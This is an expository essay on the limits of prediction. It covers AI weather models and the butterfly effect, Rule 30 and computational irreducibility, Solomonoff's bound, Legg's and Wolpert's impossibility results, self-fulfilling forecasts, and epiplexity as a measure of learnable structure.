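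In another experiment, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. The new starting states then removed 31% of GraphCast's error, down from 79%, and 21% of Pangu-Weather's, up from 14%. Part of the original improvement therefore seems to come from a more accurate estimate of the atmosphere. The check isn't perfect, because the two models may share mistakes. *The physics of AI weather models* (Craig, Selz and colleagues, 2026) finds that different AI models represent the atmosphere in similar ways, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

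Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer limit, because they can't separate real correction from overfitting. A longer limit is still possible, but their work is no longer strong evidence for one.

### The missing butterfly effect

There is a second reason not to use AI models to measure the limit. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran Pangu-Weather from several starting states that differed by tiny amounts. The differences grew only slowly, whereas in a standard weather model they grew fast. If the real atmosphere behaved as it does in Pangu-Weather, ever better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

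Selz and Craig later repeated the test with six AI models, using differences a thousand times smaller than today's uncertainty about the starting state. They compared the results with a physics-based model detailed enough to simulate storm clouds directly. In some AI models, the differences did not grow rapidly at first. In others, numerical noise caused rapid early growth, and in some cases the behaviour changed when the same model ran on a different kind of processor. None of the AI models reproduced the rapid early growth in a physically consistent way.

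Both this test and a newer one by Chen and colleagues used a single starting date, 26 June 2021. The newer test examined four models designed to produce a realistic range of forecasts. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones as expected, but the models were poor at reproducing the rapid early growth of the smallest errors.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They trained 12 identical networks on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well but lacked the butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at short intervals showed a similar effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate.

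Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. It has four separate networks, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Small errors grow rapidly in the 1-hour network and slowly in the 24-hour network, but the 1-hour network's forecasts stay useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour network. Some of that loss may come from ordinary mistakes that accumulate with each step, because the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period.

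The researchers also trained a network to run the weather backwards, and it remained skilful for 6.5 days into the past. Physical equations fail at this almost immediately because friction erases small differences as time runs forward, so tiny errors grow rapidly when time is reversed. The network succeeded because it had learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, which included the average effect of small motions on large ones but not the errors that those motions create.

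This explains how AI models can forecast well and still be a poor guide to the ultimate limit. Errors in a forecast's initial conditions are currently too large for the butterfly effect to matter much, so a model that doesn't reproduce the effect loses little accuracy. If those errors became ten times smaller, the same model could be badly overconfident. But the physics-based simulations are models too, and their two-week limit can't yet be checked against real forecasts because no one can measure the atmosphere accurately enough.

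### Forecasts for a month or a season

A seasonal forecast gives the chance that the next three months will be, for example, warmer or wetter than usual, not the weather on a particular day. Such forecasts can have skill because the ocean changes much more slowly than the air. An El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, can last for many months and shift the odds of rain and heat in distant regions.

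Averaging makes these small shifts easier to detect. Suppose daily temperatures in a town typically differ from normal by 5°C, and a season contains about 18 independent spells of weather. The random variation in the season's average is then 5/√18, or about 1.2°C. If a warm ocean raises temperatures by 1°C, the effect is too small to detect on any one day but almost as large as the random variation in the average. Forecasters can predict this shift without knowing when any particular storm will arrive.

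Between two weeks and two months ahead, the starting state of the air matters less, and the ocean has had little time to affect the weather. Reliable forecasts in this range are still largely out of reach, according to NSF NCAR's *Chasing subseasonal forecasts with AI*. But AI has caught up with physics-based models on one important pattern, a band of tropical rain that moves slowly eastward around the globe. *Subseasonal forecasting and MJO teleconnections in machine learning weather prediction models*, by Peings, Dong and colleagues, found that two AI models predict it as well as ECMWF's physics-based model does.

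Running a daily AI model for longer often fails. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine models for a simulated year and found that unstable ones could produce impossible values, drift away from a realistic climate or lose the seasonal cycle.

### How much room is left

If the two-week estimate is right, the limit for forecasting daily mid-latitude weather is 14 or 15 days. Before AI models arrived, forecasts were already useful out to nine or ten days, about two-thirds of that limit. AI models now produce forecasts with much less computing power and, on most standard measures, greater accuracy, but none of these studies shows a real-time forecast that closes the remaining gap of about five days.

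Closing it would require much better knowledge of the atmosphere's present state. New instruments could supply some of that knowledge, and a more intelligent system might extract more from existing observations. The starting states that improved both GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts suggest that ERA5 leaves some room for such improvement, although Vonich and Hakim needed data on the later weather to find them.

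Five more days would extend the useful forecast by about half, which would be valuable to farmers, shipping companies and emergency planners. But it would be a modest gain from a nearly perfect model and a tenth of today's error in the starting conditions. There may be more room to improve forecasts of extreme storms within the current range, where AI models still make some of their worst mistakes.

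## What limits do logic and computation set for any predictor?

Weather forecasts become less accurate over time because forecasters cannot measure the atmosphere exactly. But some systems are hard to predict even for someone who knows the rule they follow and their exact starting state, because working out the result takes so much computation.

### A rule with no known shortcut

Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that changes by a fixed rule. At each step, if a cell or its right-hand neighbour is black, the cell takes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's colour. Otherwise it takes that neighbour's colour. If 1 is black and 0 is white, a single black cell grows into 111, then 11001, then 1101111. MathWorld lists the centre cell's colours as starting 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and the sequence looks random as far as anyone has computed it.

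In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about this column: whether it ever starts repeating, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the *n*th cell always takes at least about *n* operations. The column doesn't repeat in its first billion steps, and 500,025,038 of those cells are black. These observations don't settle the questions, which require proofs. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) states that its results do not answer them. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out a column that stays the same colour, which is much easier than ruling out every repeating pattern.

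Rule 90 has a shortcut for predicting the colour of its centre cell. Under this rule, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. A single black cell grows into a symmetrical pattern, so the centre cell's neighbours always match and the centre is white at every later step. Anyone can therefore predict its colour at the trillionth step without calculating the earlier steps. For Rule 30, the obvious way to find the centre cell's colour at step *n* is to fill in all the rows above it, which takes roughly *n*² updates, or about 10¹⁸ for the billionth step.

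Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome faster than by running it step by step. He expects such processes to be common. Under his Principle of Computational Equivalence, natural processes are computations, and the complicated ones are as sophisticated as any computation a brain or computer could use to predict them. A predictor therefore has no general way to find their outcomes without working through every step.

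The failure to find a shortcut is only weak evidence that none exists. Wolfram himself compares the central column of Rule 30 with the digits of π. Until the 1990s, people assumed that finding a distant digit required finding all the earlier ones, but in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to skip them. Even a proof that finding the *n*th cell in the column takes at least *n* operations would not rule out a method that finds the billionth cell a billion times faster than the obvious one.

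### Pockets of reducibility

According to Wolfram, irreducible systems always contain infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, which are features a predictor can work out with little computation. For example, the left side of Rule 30's pattern is orderly, and the boundary of the orderly region moves left by about a quarter of a cell per step. Rule 30 also produces nearly equal numbers of black and white cells. If that balance continues, a forecaster who doesn't run the rule can give each distant centre cell a 50% chance of being black and expect a Brier score of 0.25. Only computation can reduce the remaining uncertainty, and a forecaster who runs the rule scores 0.

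In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram concludes that AI will never solve all of science, because irreducible processes, whose outcomes can't be found without working through every step, will always produce surprises. He does expect AI to help find new pockets of reducibility, where shortcuts exist. As a test, he trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton to predict the second half of each pattern from the first. It did well on simple patterns but was only vaguely right on complicated ones.

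This experiment is a poor guide to what AI can do in general. The network had only about 800,000 adjustable numbers, and Wolfram concedes that better engineering might change even his broad conclusions. The network also had to predict the result without running the rule. An AI system that can write and run a program can calculate the answer, as a human scientist would.

A predictor can't skip steps in an irreducible process, but it can carry them out quickly. A person with a pencil might work out a few thousand cells in a day, while computers have followed Rule 30's centre column for a billion steps. Machines therefore have their largest advantage over people on problems that have no shortcut.

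Wolfram's claim that there are infinitely many pockets of reducibility also counts against the idea that learnable structure will run out. If he is right, science will never be finished, and an AI system will always have more to discover. But he doesn't estimate how useful the undiscovered pockets are, and whether progress slows would depend on that.

### What mathematicians have proved

The firmest results begin with Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop. This is known as the halting problem. In 1990 Cristopher Moore extended the result to moving systems. In the problem he studied, as described in *Undecidable problems* (2012), space is divided into a finite number of regions, and a simple linear formula for each region determines where a point moves next. Moore proved that no algorithm can determine in every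 case whether a given starting point will ever reach the origin.

The proof uses the moving point as a computer. The digits of one coordinate store the memory to the left of the place the computer is reading, and the digits of another store the memory to the right. To read the next place, the system shifts the digits of both numbers, which takes only multiplication, division and addition. The formulas bring the point to the origin exactly when the program stops, so anyone who could always predict whether the point reaches the origin could solve the halting problem. *Robust non-computability of dynamical systems and computability of robust dynamical systems* (2023) uses a similar encoding to construct a system with a stable resting state, and no algorithm can work out which starting points lead to that state.

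This differs from chaos because, as *Biological arrow of time* (2024) explains, the long-term behaviour stays unpredictable even if the forecaster knows the starting state exactly. But the result concerns what will *ever* happen, and the forecaster can still calculate where the point will be after 1,000 steps.

*A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) discusses the obvious objection that these constructions need unrealistic precision. Storing *n* bits in a single coordinate takes a precision of about 2⁻ⁿ, so a position measured in metres and exact to the Planck length could hold only about 116 bits. A real system with a finite number of distinguishable states and a fixed rule must eventually repeat itself, so in principle someone could work out its whole future.

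In practice that could still take too long. Wolfram ran Rule 30 on small rings of *n* cells and found that the pattern repeats after about 2^(0.63*n*) steps. If the trend continues, a ring of 200 cells would take about 10³⁸ steps to repeat.

Mathematicians have proved that the cellular automaton Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given enough space and time, so some questions about its long-term behaviour are undecidable. Single Lunch's *Why Stephen Wolfram's research program is a dead end* (2020) calls this the only notable scientific result in Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science*. Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* lists the same property as unproved for Rule 30.

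None of this shows how common such behaviour is in nature. Rojas and Yampolsky (2026), in *The computational capacity of the Logistic family*, asked how common it is in one well-studied set of systems, which repeatedly replace *x* with *ax*(1 − *x*) for a fixed *a* between 0 and 4. They recorded whether *x* was above or below one half at each step, and asked whether a given pattern would ever appear. For some values of *a*, this question is as hard as the halting problem, but the chance of picking such a value at random is zero. For almost every *a*, an algorithm that can look up *a* as precisely as it needs can answer the question reasonably fast.

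Guinn's chaotic rule, *x*² − 1.9, belongs to this family after a change of scale, with *a* at about 3.93. So a system can be hopeless to forecast from an approximate measurement even though most systems of its kind present no deep computational obstacle. This result covers one family of simple equations, and nobody knows whether the weather or a cell resembles its typical members or its exceptions. Wolfram's view that irreducibility is everywhere in nature remains a conjecture.

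### What an ideal learner could achieve

So far the forecaster has known the rule. A learner has to find it from data, and a theorem Ray Solomonoff published in 1978 shows how well an ideal learner would do.

Suppose the world produces a sequence of 0s and 1s, and that some computer program can calculate the true probability of each next symbol. The sequence can be partly random, as long as its probabilities are computable. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest such program. At step *t*, let *p*ₜ be the true probability that the next symbol is 1, and let *q*ₜ be the ideal predictor's probability. Solomonoff proved that

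expected total of (*p*ₜ − *q*ₜ)² over all time ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × *K* ≈ 0.35*K*.

The term (*p* − *q*)² is the avoidable part of the Brier score. For a world with a 1,000-bit program, the expected total of this term is at most about 347, however long the sequence. Over a million predictions, it adds an average of less than 0.0004 per prediction to the unavoidable part, which stays the same.

The ideal predictor does this by considering every computable world. It gives each one a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so worlds with shorter programs start with more weight. It then shifts weight towards the worlds that predict the data well. Because the true world starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, the predictor always gives the observed sequence at least 2⁻ᴷ times its true probability.

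In a world with no randomness, the true probability of the observed sequence is 1, so the predictor's probability for it never falls below 2⁻ᴷ. Each time the predictor gives the correct symbol less than a 50% chance, its probability for the sequence more than halves, so this can happen at most *K* times. The same reasoning covers random worlds, where the predictor's expected loss, measured in logarithms, never exceeds *K* bits. A standard inequality converts this into the limit on squared errors.

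In this sense, a computable world contains only a finite amount of structure to learn. Even Rule 30's centre column has a short program, so Solomonoff's ideal predictor would soon stop making mistakes about it. This is compatible with Wolfram's infinitely many pockets of reducibility, because that predictor has unlimited computing power and never needs a shortcut. A learner with limited computing power can still benefit from finding new shortcuts long after it knows the rule.

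But a finite bound can still be enormous. If the shortest program for our surroundings is a trillion bits long, the formula allows a total penalty of about 347 billion, far more than anyone could accumulate in a lifetime of forecasting. The theorem gives no value of *K* for the real world and no estimate of how much of its structure people have already learned.

Nobody can build the ideal predictor. It would have to determine what every possible program will output, including programs that run forever without producing another symbol, and Turing's result implies that no procedure can always identify such programs. Human brains and AI systems both fall short of this ideal, but the theorem doesn't establish how far.

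Solomonoff's formula limits the errors that learning can remove. *Fundamental Limits of Prediction, Generalization, and Recursion* (Fang and Zhu, 2020) calculates a minimum for the errors that remain. This minimum depends on the outcome's entropy, or average uncertainty, given all the data available at the time of the prediction. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature, given these data, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°C. No algorithm can have a typical (root-mean-square) error below 2°C. Each extra bit of information about the outcome can at most halve this minimum. The result holds for any method of prediction, so it applies equally to a meteorologist and a neural network with the same data.

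### Every real predictor has a blind spot

Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that every predictor we can actually run, unlike Solomonoff's ideal, fails completely on some sequence hardly more complex than the predictor itself.

For any predictor that is itself a program, another program can write a sequence of 0s and 1s that the predictor always gets wrong. At each step, the second program runs the predictor on the sequence so far and adds the symbol it didn't predict. The second program is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse its answers. Stating probabilities doesn't help, because the second program can add whichever symbol the predictor gives the lower probability.

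Suppose a predictor always chooses the more common symbol so far, or 0 if there is a tie, and each symbol in the sequence is the opposite of what it predicts. It first predicts 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then predicts 1, so the next symbol is 0. The symbols are now tied again, so the pattern repeats and the sequence is 101010... A predictor can therefore be wrong every time on a sequence that is easy for other predictors.

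A general predictor must therefore be complex. Suppose a predictor can eventually learn every sequence that has a program of up to *n* bits. If its own program were much shorter than *n* bits, it would fail to learn one of those sequences, so its program must be at least about *n* bits long. Legg also proved that predictors of roughly this length exist, so the need for complexity does not rule out general predictors.

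The sequences that require this complexity are almost impossible to compute. Legg describes a short program that eventually learns every sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to calculate. It runs every program of up to *n* bits for a very long time and predicts with one that fits the data. But by the hundredth prediction, this would take more than 10⁶⁰ steps. For any sequence that the world could feasibly produce, the main obstacle is therefore computing time. By the same argument, Legg notes, a predictor that can learn every sequence computable within a given time per symbol must itself need about that much time or more.

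If a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, the brain has the same kind of blind spot. The theorem favours machines, if it favours either side, because engineers can give a machine more memory and computing power, while a brain can grow very little.

### Why the average over all worlds is misleading

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises the no-free-lunch theorems as showing that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. This result appears to rule out general intelligence.

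Treating every sequence as equally likely assumes that the past contains no information about the future, so learning doesn't help. For example, there are eight possible sequences of three binary symbols. If they are all equally likely and a learner has seen 1, 1, only 111 and 110 remain, each with a 50% chance. The learner is therefore equally likely to be right whether it predicts that the pattern will continue or break. The same is true after a million symbols.

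Almost none of the sequences in this average have any structure worth learning. There are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 symbols, but fewer than 2⁸⁰ programs shorter than 80 bits, so fewer than one sequence in a million can be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the sequence itself. Real data do have structure. Tomorrow's temperature is usually close to today's, nearby places tend to have similar weather, and the laws of physics stay the same from day to day. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* argues that practical problems likewise share features, such as smoothness and locality, that a learning algorithm can exploit.

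Solomonoff's predictor avoids the theorem because it gives simple worlds more weight instead of treating all sequences as equally likely. The no-free-lunch theorems show that every successful learner relies on some assumption about the world, and that a learner whose assumptions suit our world would do badly in a sufficiently different one. They don't show that machines cannot learn a wide range of tasks, because the same argument would apply to humans, who can.

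### When the predictor is part of the world

Every real predictor is part of the universe it predicts, unlike the all-knowing intelligence Laplace imagined, which looks at the universe from outside. To study what this implies, Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, describes any system that predicts, observes or remembers as an "inference device", which receives a question and later answers yes or no. Both the question and the answer are physical events in the universe the device describes.

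If the device is asked whether its answer to this question will be no, it cannot answer correctly. If it says yes, the correct answer is no, and if it says no, the correct answer is yes. So every device has at least one question about the universe that it cannot answer correctly. This is true even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum uncertainty, and even for a device more powerful than any computer. Adding a second device to answer that question doesn't remove the limit, because the two together form a larger device that has its own unanswerable question.

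Wolpert's second theorem shows that two devices cannot both reliably predict each other if people can set them up independently. For example, one device, Bob, could be asked whether the other, Alice, will answer yes, while Alice is asked whether Bob will answer no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one of them must be wrong.

Wolpert calls the proofs almost trivial, and the first theorem affects almost none of science. A device that can't predict its own answer to one contrived question might still predict every eclipse and every election. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), he claims to have proved Laplace wrong only "in a limited sense". The second theorem has more practical interest because it rules out only mutual prediction. An AI system could reliably predict a person who could not reliably predict it, or the reverse,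 and the theorem doesn't determine which of them would have the advantage.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Wolpert's awkward question is artificial, but something similar happens whenever people react to a forecast. Suppose a city publishes the probability *q* that a bridge will be jammed, and that drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is high. The actual chance of a jam is 0.9 − 0.6*q*. If the city says 90%, so many drivers stay away that the chance falls to 36%. To be accurate, the forecast has to equal the chance that it produces:

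*q* = 0.9 − 0.6*q*, so *q* = 0.5625.

A forecast of about 56% is accurate even though everyone reacts to it. At least one accurate forecast always exists when the real chance changes with the forecast without sudden jumps. Wolpert argues, against an older claim, that a prediction can account for the effect of people learning about it, and he points out that engineers routinely design control systems that do this.

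However, the accurate published forecast is less informative than a secret one would be. If the city kept its forecast secret and drivers behaved as if the chance of a jam were zero, a jam would have a 90% probability, and the best expected Brier score would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. After publication, the best expected score is 0.5625 × 0.4375, or about 0.246, which is barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Publishing the forecast makes jams harder to predict, but it also prevents more than a third of them.

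Sometimes no public forecast can be accurate. Suppose every driver avoids the bridge if the forecast chance of a jam is 50% or higher, and uses it otherwise. A forecast below 50% then causes a jam, and a forecast of 50% or higher prevents one. Like Legg's program, the drivers wait for the prediction and then do the opposite. A forecaster who understood them perfectly could predict the traffic in private, but could not publish a forecast that came true.

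Some forecasts instead make themselves come true. A forecast that a bank will fail may lead depositors to withdraw their money and cause it to fail, while a reassuring forecast may keep the bank open. Either forecast could be accurate, so the forecaster's choice partly decides what happens. More intelligence would not remove this problem, and a widely trusted AI system might face it more often than a human expert, because more people would act on its forecasts.

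## How much structure is there to learn?

Solomonoff's theorem limits the total error that learning can remove, but it gives no figure for the real world. Information theory has measures of learnable structure, for a single prediction and for everything a learner might observe.

### Splitting up one prediction

If an outcome *Y* takes each value *y* with probability *p*(*y*), its entropy, or average uncertainty in bits, is

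*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain event has an entropy of 0. In the factory where 30% of the machines will break down, the outcome for each machine has an entropy of 0.88 bits.

Suppose the forecaster also has a clue *X*, such as the result of an inspection. The average uncertainty that remains is *H*(*Y*|*X*), which is the irreducible part for anyone who has only that clue. The predictable part is the mutual information, the amount by which the clue reduces uncertainty:

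*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*).

The engineer's inspection sorted the machines into a group with a 90% chance of breaking down and a group with a 5% chance. The groups' entropies are 0.47 and 0.29 bits, and their average, weighted by group size, is 0.34 bits. The inspection therefore provides 0.88 − 0.34 = 0.54 bits of information per machine.

A third quantity describes how much a forecaster has to keep track of. An inspection report may run to many pages, but only the machine's risk group affects the forecast. If we treat all clues that lead to the same forecast as one state, *c*(*X*), the entropy of that state is the statistical complexity:

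*C* = *H*(*c*(*X*)).

In the factory, *C* is 0.87 bits, the uncertainty about which group a machine belongs to.

### When expertise earns little

Dividing *I* by *C* gives a domain's predictive efficiency, which measures how much expertise improves prediction relative to the information it requires. The ratio can be extremely small, but it can't exceed 1, because a state can't provide more information about the outcome than it contains.

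Suppose someone tosses 100 fair coins, counts the heads, and then tosses one more coin whose chance of landing heads equals the share of heads in the first 100. After 53 heads, for example, the chance is 53%. The 100 tosses contain 100 bits, but only the count affects the last toss, and its entropy is about 4.4 bits. The count is almost always close to 50, so knowing it barely helps predict the last toss.

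Let *d* be the difference between the final coin's chance of heads and one half. For small *d*, the coin's entropy is about 1 − 2.885*d*² bits. The average value of *d*² is 0.25/100 = 0.0025, so the predictable part is only about 2.885 × 0.0025, or 0.007 bits.

| | Factory inspection | 100 coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty without the clue, *H*(*Y*) | 0.88 bits | 1 bit |
| Uncertainty with the clue, *H*(*Y*\|*X*) | 0.34 bits | 0.993 bits |
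| Predictable part, *I* | 0.54 bits | 0.007 bits |
| Statistical complexity, *C* | 0.87 bits | 4.4 bits |
| Efficiency, *I*/*C* | 0.62 | 0.0017 |

A forecaster who counts all the heads can expect a Brier score of 0.2475 on the last toss, and one who ignores them and says 50% can expect 0.25. If long-range political forecasting resembles the coin game, an expert could study for decades and barely beat a sensible novice. But that is only a guess. To test it, we would need to measure both *I* and *C* for politics, and the ratio alone doesn't give us a way to do that.

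A low ratio on one task also doesn't make intelligence useless overall. An intelligent forecaster would notice that 50% is nearly the best possible answer, stop counting coins and work on something else. The average benefit of intelligence depends on the tasks a system can choose, including those with much higher ratios.

Even a small number of bits can be valuable. If a gambler can bet on the last toss at even odds, and each time stakes the fraction of their money that maximizes long-run growth, the money grows at about 0.007 bits per round, doubling roughly every 138 rounds. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) uses this link between bits and wealth to derive a limit on how fast a trading strategy can outgrow the market. The ratio *I*/*C* doesn't account for the stakes or for how many times a forecaster can use the same advantage.

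### Does structure run out?

The same measure can apply to everything a learner will ever see. In *Predictability, Complexity, and Learning* (2001), William Bialek, Ilya Nemenman and Naftali Tishby studied how much information the past contains about the future, and how that amount grows as the past gets longer.

Let *S*(*T*) be the entropy of *T* observations. For a process whose statistics stay the same over time, we can write it as

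*S*(*T*) = *hT* + *S*₁(*T*),

where *h* is the fresh uncertainty that each observation adds and *S*₁ is a remainder that grows more slowly than *T*. The mutual information between *T* past observations and *U* future ones is *S*(*T*) + *S*(*U*) − *S*(*T* + *U*). The terms in *h* cancel. As the future becomes very long, only *S*₁(*T*) remains, so this remainder is the information that the past holds about the future.

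Bialek and his colleagues found that the information past records carry about the future can behave in three ways as the records get longer. In the first, it levels off at a finite value. Suppose tomorrow's weather, wet or dry, matches today's 90% of the time, and the forecaster knows this rule. Today's weather then carries 0.53 bits of information about the future, and a thousand years of older records add nothing.

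It grows logarithmically when a learner has to estimate a fixed number of unknown quantities. For a coin with an unknown bias, each fourfold increase in the number of tosses halves the error in the estimate, which adds about one bit. With *K* unknown quantities, each fourfold increase adds about *K* bits.

Finally, it can grow as a power of the number of observations. This happens when no fixed list of quantities describes the process, for example when a learner has to discover the shape of a curve and more data reveal finer detail. The last column of the table shows one example, growth with the square root of the number of observations.

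| Observations | Weather with a known rule | Coin with an unknown bias | Square-root growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.53 bits | 2.7 bits | 10 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.53 bits | 6.0 bits | 100 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.53 bits | 9.4 bits | 1,000 bits |

The argument for a nearby ceiling assumes that learnable structure is finite. Only the weather example fits that assumption directly. In the coin and curve examples, the amount to learn keeps growing, although Solomonoff's bound implies that this growth must eventually stop if a finite program generates the data. A learner could still be very far from that point.

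The same result gives some support to the weaker claim that learning has diminishing returns. Because *S*₁ always grows more slowly than *T*, the predictive information per observation falls towards zero in all three cases. With square-root growth, 10,000 times as many observations contain only 100 times as much predictive information.

### Structure for a limited learner

These measures assume a learner with unlimited computing power, which no person or AI system has. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for learners with limited computing power. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the amount of structural information that such a learner can extract from data.

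The definition starts from data compression. A sender can transmit a dataset in two parts. The first is a program *P* that assigns a probability to every possible dataset. The second is a code that identifies the actual dataset, and it is log₂(1/*p*) bits long if *P* gave that dataset probability *p*. A longer program can capture more patterns and so shorten the code, but it is worth sending only if the code shrinks by more bits than the program grows.

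Finzi and colleagues allow only programs that finish within a time limit *T*. Among these, let *P*\* be the program that makes the expected total as short as possible:

*P*\* minimises |*P*| + E[log₂(1/*P*(*X*))].

Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and E is the average over the datasets that might occur. The epiplexity, *S*_T(*X*) = |*P*\*|, is the length of the winning program, *P*\*. The time-bounded entropy, *H*_T(*X*) = E[log₂(1/*P*\*(*X*))], is the expected length of the second part, and it measures the information that still looks random.

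A million tosses of a fair coin have an entropy of a million bits but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. The pattern 010101... has almost no entropy or epiplexity. A rich dataset such as a library has high epiplexity, because describing it efficiently takes a long program.

The time limit makes the biggest difference for pseudorandom numbers, which a computer generates from a short random seed. If a generator stretches a 256-bit seed to a million bits, the output has an ordinary entropy of only 256 bits, since the seed determines all of it. But if the generator is good, no feasible program can tell the output from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output's time-bounded entropy is almost a million bits and its epiplexity is close to zero. The proof assumes that such generators exist, as does modern cryptography.

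The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* gives an example from mathematics. A short program could produce every theorem that the proof-checking software Lean accepts by listing all possible texts and testing each one, so mathematics has very little structure for a learner with unlimited time. That program is hopelessly slow, so a learner with limited time does better with a longer program that stores useful lemmas and methods.

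### Reading structure off a learning curve

No one can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the programs. A network's loss is the average number of bits it needs to encode the next piece of data. Their simpler method is to plot this loss during training and measure the area between the curve and its final level.

Suppose a network's loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits to 3 bits over a million pieces of data. The area between the curve and the final loss is ½ × 2 × 1,000,000, or a million bits. If a second network's loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits to 3 over a thousand pieces of another dataset, the area is a thousand bits. Both networks end up predicting equally well, but by this estimate the first learned a thousand times as much.

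This method isn't rigorous, because it relies on a heuristic to separate what the network learned from the randomness in its data. In the stricter method, a "student" network learns from data that a "teacher" network generates, and the researchers add up the gap between the two networks' predictions at each step. The simpler method usually gives a figure several times larger, although both methods tend to rank datasets similarly. The stricter method takes 2 to 10 times as long.

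### Three apparent paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity to explain three ways in which classical information theory seems to conflict with what AI systems do.

According to classical information theory, a deterministic calculation can't add information to its input. Yet the game-playing program AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, which fit into a few hundred bytes, and played against itself until it was better than any human. Its network has tens of millions of adjustable numbers. With unlimited computing power, a short program could find perfect moves by checking every possible continuation, so there would be very little to learn. A player with limited computing power can't check them all, so it has to learn which positions are strong and which plans work.

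To test the idea in a simpler setting, Finzi and colleagues trained networks on three cellular automata. Each network saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. For Rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the networks quickly learned to predict perfectly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. For Rule 30, the networks made no progress, which gave maximum entropy and no epiplexity. For Rule 54, which produces moving shapes that collide, the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high. The programs for all three rules are about equally short and take the same number of steps to run.

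Classical theory also implies that the total information in a dataset doesn't depend on the order in which it is read, but order matters for learners with limited computation. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games in two formats, one with the moves first and the other with the final position first. It is easy to work out the final position from the moves, but much harder to work out the moves from the final position. With enough computation, the position-first format produced both higher entropy and higher epiplexity.

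They then trained the networks further on two new tasks. Both networks did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the one that had seen the final position first was much better at judging which side was ahead. Its original prediction task had been harder, and it seems to have learned more about chess as a result.

The third paradox concerns the idea that a model can at best reproduce the process that generated its data. A novelist can choose the murderer before writing the clues, but a reader has to solve the crime to predict the name, which takes a skill the novelist didn't use.

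In one experiment, the networks saw a row of 32 cells with up to five hidden, and predicted the result of running Rule 30 for four steps. To predict well, they had to infer the hidden cells from the parts of the result they had already seen. The networks reached the theoretical minimum loss, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. Epiplexity rose too, because the networks had to learn a method of inference that the program generating the data doesn't contain.

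### When noise turns into pattern

Epiplexity depends on the learner's computing budget, so the same data can look random to one learner and structured to another. Finzi and colleagues expect that a learner with more computation will usually find patterns in some of what had looked like noise, raising epiplexity and lowering time-bounded entropy.

But this doesn't always happen. In another experiment with Rule 54, some networks predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others wrote out 16 intermediate rows first. At small budgets the direct method worked better, and its epiplexity rose as those networks learned more about the moving shapes. Past a certain budget, writing out the rows suddenly worked better, and epiplexity fell sharply, probably because the networks had discovered the simple rule and no longer needed to learn about the shapes.

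Sometimes learning the structure takes too much computation. In principle, one could predict the pseudorandom generator's output by trying every 256-bit seed, but there are about 10⁷⁷ seeds, so the output will always look random to any physical learner.

A learner can also find useful structure in a chaotic system when it can no longer predict the system's state. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions trace a butterfly-shaped pattern. The model had to predict the state so far ahead that any starting error would have grown by a factor of about 10¹³. Knowing the starting state barely helped, but the model still learned the shape of the butterfly, and so how likely the system was to be in each region.

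If computation can create structure for a limited learner, AI systems can keep improving after they have read all existing text. They can generate more material through self-play, mathematical proof or simulation. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) applies this to physics: running a simulation gives a learner access to structure that was only implicit in the equations.

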